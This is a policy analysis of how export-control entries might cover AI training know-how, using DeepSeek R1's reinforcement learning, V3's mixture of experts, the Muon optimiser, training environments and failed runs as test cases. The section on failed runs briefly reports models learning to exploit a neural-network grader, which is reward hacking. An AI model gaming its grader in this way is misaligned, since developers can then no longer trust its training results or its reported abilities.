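Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, A is about 1.73 for each right answer and about −0.58 for each wrong one.

Over 10,400 steps, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The extra training took little computing power. Each step used 512 answers, and even if every answer had reached the limit of 65,536 tokens, generating and training on all the answers would have taken roughly 10²³ operations. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that training V3 itself took 2.9 × 10²⁴, about thirty times as many.

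That experimental model's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained the final R1 in more stages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the company had the model write candidate answers, kept the best ones, and trained on about 800,000 examples that included them. DeepSeek therefore used both reinforcement learning and data filtering, and an exporter might describe the reinforcement learning as data filtering.

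### DeepSeek-V3's mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small sub-networks, or "experts", and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. Researchers had used the general idea for decades before V3.

DeepSeek described its main refinements in *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), eleven months before it released V3. The company cut each expert into several smaller ones and set aside a few shared experts that process every token. Choosing two of 16 experts to be active allows 120 combinations. Cutting each expert into four and choosing eight of the resulting 64 allows more than 4.4 billion, for the same amount of computation. DeepSeek reported that a 16-billion-parameter model built this way matched Meta's Llama 2 7B with about 40 percent of the computation.

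V3 also had a new way of spreading work across its experts. If a model sends most tokens to the same few experts, the chips that hold them become overloaded. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training error, but this penalty can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead made overused experts slightly less likely to receive the next tokens and underused ones slightly more likely.

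The new method did better than the usual penalty at both of the larger scales DeepSeek tried, but the gain could be small. In a test with one-billion-parameter models, it lowered the loss from 2.258 to 2.253. The usual penalty also reached 2.253 when DeepSeek measured balance across a whole batch of text instead of within each sequence. So two methods that an engineer would describe differently reached the same loss.

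Others copied the design quickly. In February 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot trained a smaller model using a version of V3's architecture, and by March *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) had set out the architecture's equations for other researchers.

### The Muon optimiser

Keller Jordan, a machine-learning researcher, posted the Muon optimiser online in October 2024. Most optimisers adjust each weight separately, but Muon adjusts a whole matrix of weights at once. It keeps a running total, M, of the recent slopes of the error. Any such matrix can be written as

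M = USVᵀ

where U and V hold a set of directions and S holds the strength of each. Muon replaces M with UVᵀ, which makes all the strengths equal to 1. If M has a strength of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the model now learns equally from both. Calculating UVᵀ exactly is slow, so Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication.

Jordan's *Muon optimizer*, a page where anyone can download the code, reports a gain of more than 30 percent in how much a model learns from each sample. The tests used small models, and Moonshot's researchers found that the gain shrank in larger ones because some weights grew too large. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes two fixes. One is to shrink every weight slightly at each step, which developers already did with other optimisers. The other is to scale each matrix's update to suit its shape. With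 these changes, Muon needed only about 52 percent of the compute that AdamW, the standard optimiser, needed for the same result. The researchers used this version to train a 16-billion-parameter model on 5.7 trillion tokens and published their code.

Other researchers have measured very different gains:

- *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon needed 10 to 15 percent fewer tokens than AdamW.
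- *Muon* (2025), a separate study with a mixture-of-experts design, put the compute needed at 48 to 52 percent of AdamW's.
- *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) found that some new optimisers were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW below a billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Better tuning could double the speed of a commonly used AdamW baseline.
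- *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found that Muon always won when both optimisers had the same data, but that AdamW was faster by the clock on language models, because the standard Muon code took up more than half of the training time.

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers choose settings for larger models. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that the gains from optimisers like Muon last only if developers adjust the settings correctly as models grow. Developers evidently found the gains worthwhile. The programmer varunneal lists Moonshot's Kimi K2 among the models trained with Muon, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4.

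### A commissioned training environment

Dagher describes a commissioned environment as software in which the AI acts, a set of tasks, and programs that check whether the AI has completed them. Much of the environment's value comes from the people who build it. For one recent set of tasks, the supplier Mercor hired 256 professionals with an average of nearly 13 years of experience, including former consultants, bankers and lawyers. Each spent five to ten days building simulated companies with their own files and working software.

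Price is the best evidence of what such knowledge is worth. Developers pay four to five times as much for an environment sold only to them as for one sold to several customers, because exclusivity keeps it from competitors. The evidence that environments improve models is weaker. The research company SemiAnalysis wrote that access to one American supplier's environments "played a huge part" in improving two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, but Dagher cites no experiment that separates their effect from the rest of the training. A bad environment can teach the model the wrong behaviour, and the developer may have to discard the training run.

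### An engineer's account of failed runs

Suppose an engineer who has just left an American AI company spends an hour on the phone telling a former classmate abroad what went wrong in training. Published failures show what the engineer might say. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to grade reasoning because models learned to exploit the grader in large training runs. It also found that a setting from the first stage of R1's reinforcement learning made the model incoherent in the second. Moonshot found that plain Muon loses its advantage in larger models. Each of these findings fits in a sentence or two, as Toner says AI trade secrets often do.

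The value of a call like this is hard to document, but developers clearly spend a lot on finding out what doesn't work. DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of $5.6 million for training V3 excludes earlier research and trial experiments. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* describes an efficient way of choosing settings that leaves "more than 20%" of the compute for the final run, so up to four-fifths can go on the search. The classmate's savings depend on which of the same mistakes their employer would have made.

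### Applying each definition

The table below applies five simplified entries, most of them close to the drafts in earlier sections:

- **Compute:** technology "required" for a model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations.
- **Performance:** technology "required" for a model that scores 60 percent or more on AIME 2024 with one attempt per question.
- **Name:** unpublished information about a technique that the entry names in ordinary technical language.
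- **Effect:** technology with a compute-equivalent gain of 2 or more, meaning that it does the work of at least twice the training compute.
- **Recipient:** any unpublished information about training AI models that goes to a listed developer.

The table assumes that an American company had each piece of know-how while it was still secret. Each cell gives an answer for that period, followed by an example of harmless work that the same entry would cover. The author reached these answers by applying the wording, and they are not legal rulings.

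| Know-how | Compute | Performance | Name | Effect | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | No. Covers restart tools for a large medical model | Yes, after a test. Covers better maths tutors | Yes, unless the sender calls it data filtering. Covers homework helpers | Probably, but the gain is hard to measure. Covers cheaper maths tutors | Only if listed. Covers advice on a shopping chatbot |
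| V3's mixture of experts | No. Covers storage systems for large runs | No. Covers cleaner maths data for schools | Yes. Covers small translation models | The overall design, but not the load balancing. Covers chatbots that use less energy | Only if listed. Covers joint work on translation |
| Muon | No. Covers ways to spot faulty chips | Only if it takes a model past 60 percent. Covers tutors that show their working | Only if the drafter foresees it. Covers small image classifiers | Depends on the study. Covers faster training on X-rays | Only if listed. Covers help with a student project |
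| Commissioned environment | No. Covers scheduling software for data centres | No, if it simulates office work. Covers maths games | Yes. Covers simulators for self-driving cars | Unknown until someone trains with it. Covers practice tasks for a library assistant | Only if listed. Covers a practice help desk for a shop |
| Account of failed runs | No. Covers guides to power cuts in large runs | No. Covers advice on marking maths | Only with a term such as "experimental results". Covers most research talk | No. Covers tips that make a small model cheaper | Only if listed. Covers stories about old, harmless projects |

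The compute entry covers none of the five pieces of know-how. V3's estimated training compute is about one thirty-fourth of the 10²⁶-operation threshold, and Moonshot's first large model trained with Muon took only about 10²³ operations. Even if a training run exceeded the threshold, these methods would not be the reason it did.

The performance entry applies most clearly to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained the same base model further with little extra compute, and its AIME score rose from well below the 60 percent threshold to well above it. An official could therefore rule out a bigger computer as the cause. But AIME is an obvious choice only in hindsight. A drafter in early 2024 who was worried about hacking would probably have chosen a hacking test, and the same method might not have taken a model past the threshold on that test.

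Whether the effect entry covers Muon depends on which measurement the exporter uses. If Muon needs 52 percent of AdamW's compute, the gain is 1.92, just below the threshold. At 48 percent, the gain is 2.08, just above it. The study that found a 10 to 15 percent saving in tokens implies a gain of 1.1 to 1.2. An exporter could choose any of these figures in good faith. Measured by running time, Muon might show no gain.

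Whether the entry covers DeepSeek's design depends on what counts as one technique. The 16-billion-parameter model saves 60 percent of the compute, a 2.5-fold gain, so the entry would cover the overall design. But if the formula that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for modern transformers holds here, the load balancing alone would fall below the threshold, because lowering the loss from 2.258 to 2.253 is worth only about 16 percent more compute. A company could send the parts of the design separately and argue that each one fell below the threshold.

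Naming Muon in advance would have been difficult. Other researchers had published optimisers that equalise the directions of an update in 2015 and 2022, but the 2022 method did worse than a well-tuned older optimiser, so few people would have thought it worth controlling. An entry that named Muon's fast approximation would also miss other routes to the same result. An older optimiser called Shampoo, without its running totals, calculates

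(MMᵀ)^(−1/4) M (MᵀM)^(−1/4)

which also equals UVᵀ. Microsoft researchers later developed a related method for large clusters of chips and described it in *Dion* (2025) as "orthonormalized updates". Their reason for changing Muon was that existing versions repeated a lot of work when many chips shared a matrix. They estimated that this would slow down training at 405 billion parameters. An official would have to decide whether an entry for Muon covered a method that changed the arithmetic for such a practical reason.

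The recipient entry is the only one that can cover all five pieces, because it depends least on what the information is. It would apply to the telephone call if the classmate worked for a listed developer and the engineer knew it, but not if the classmate worked for an unlisted start-up. It would also require a licence for much harmless help to listed developers. How much this matters depends on why the government listed them.

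Assuming that an American company held the know-how favours all five entries. DeepSeek developed V3's design in China and published it, so a US licence requirement could not have kept it from Chinese developers. Jordan posted Muon publicly. Only OpenAI's method is clearly American know-how that a company kept secret. A Chinese company published its own version four months after o1's release, and governments often take longer than that to put an agreed list change into national law.

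### A composite entry

A drafter could combine the devices so that each covers some of the others' gaps. An illustrative entry might read:

*a. "Technology" "required" for the "development" or "production" of a language model that scores 60 percent or more on Test T,*

*b. if the exporter has trained, or has decided to train, a model with 10²⁶ or more operations.*

*c. Technology is "required" if the model would score below 60 percent without it, given the same training compute.*

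*d. Examples are reinforcement learning in which a program grades the answers, methods of sharing work between a model's experts, and optimisers that act on whole matrices.*

*e. The entry also covers the results of experiments on whether a method meets paragraph c, including methods that failed.*

*f. The entry does not cover published information, information that a company shares only with its own employees, or information needed to report a safety fault.*

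*g. The entry expires after twelve months unless officials find that the methods it covers are still unpublished.*

Every phrase solves one problem and creates another:

| Phrase | Failure it repairs | Failure it introduces |
|---|---|---|
| a. A model that scores 60 percent | A compute threshold misses a model once training gets cheaper | Nobody knows the score until there is a model to test |
| b. An exporter that trains at 10²⁶ | A student or hospital would have to study the entry | Start-ups, environment suppliers and former employees fall outside it |
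| c. The same training compute | A lawyer could argue that a bigger computer would have had the same effect | If either of two methods is enough by itself, neither is "required" |
| d. Named examples | An engineer could not recognise a covered method before a test | Rivals learn which methods are worth trying |
| e. Failed experiments | A "required" clause misses negative results | Most conversations between researchers are about such experiments |
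| f. Exclusions | Staff would need licences for meetings, and researchers for fault reports | Foreign employees can take what they learn home, and a fault report can reveal a method |
| g. Expiry after twelve months | Old methods stay on the list | One day's lapse is long enough to send everything abroad |

The order of the paragraphs matters because the easy checks come first. An engineer can check the examples in a minute, and a company's lawyers know whether it trains at 10²⁶ operations. Only the remaining cases need the more expensive comparison in paragraph c. This makes the entry easier to use than a test of effect alone, but a company that skips the comparison may still break the law by mistake.

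#### Reinforcement learning under the composite entry

Suppose an engineer at a large American AI company wants, in June 2024, to send a contractor in India a page on how to train a model with automatically graded answers. The company has already decided to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. It might later deny having made that decision, so a drafter could require it to keep dated plans. The Bureau of Industry and Security already asks for documents written during development to support some exemptions from the term "specially designed".

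From the named examples, the engineer would know to stop and ask. If the company's results resembled DeepSeek's, the method would also meet paragraph c, because the model would score about 16 percent without it and 78 percent with it. The engineer could no longer avoid the control by calling the method "data filtering", since paragraph c depends on the method's effect, not its name. For this method, the composite entry works better than any of its parts alone.

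The published exclusion is harder to apply. In early 2024, DeepSeek's researchers published the algorithm they later used for R1, and checking maths answers with a program was not new. Outsiders did not know that combining the two would work so well without human examples if a developer ran the training for thousands of steps and let the model write very long answers. A page that listed only the public steps would need no licence, but adding a sentence saying that the method works if training continues could make the page subject to control. That sentence is probably "technology", but an official could reasonably see it as a comment on public research.

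If officials had adopted the entry in June 2024, the publication of DeepSeek's paper would have ended control over most of the page seven months later, well before the expiry date. Until then, the entry might have slowed a foreign developer that depended on the contractor, but it could not have slowed DeepSeek, which reached the result independently.

#### The telephone call under the composite entry

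The departing engineer's call falls outside the entry, although the entry's coverage of failed experiments seems to fit it. Paragraph b applies only to an exporter that has trained or decided to train a very large model, and the engineer has left the company and is now a private individual.

The drafter could extend paragraph b to anyone who learned the information while working for such a company. If the company had tested a neural grader to see whether it could take a model past 60 percent, the engineer would then need a licence to explain that the grader had failed. After DeepSeek published the same finding, the engineer could repeat it freely, but would still need a licence to add an unpublished detail about why the grader failed. During an hour's conversation, the engineer would have to remember where each lesson came from, what the experiment was for and whether anyone had since published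 the result.

The safest course for the engineer would be to refuse to discuss training at all, so a cautious, experienced engineer might stop giving even harmless advice. An engineer who ignored the rule would leave no document for an investigator to find.
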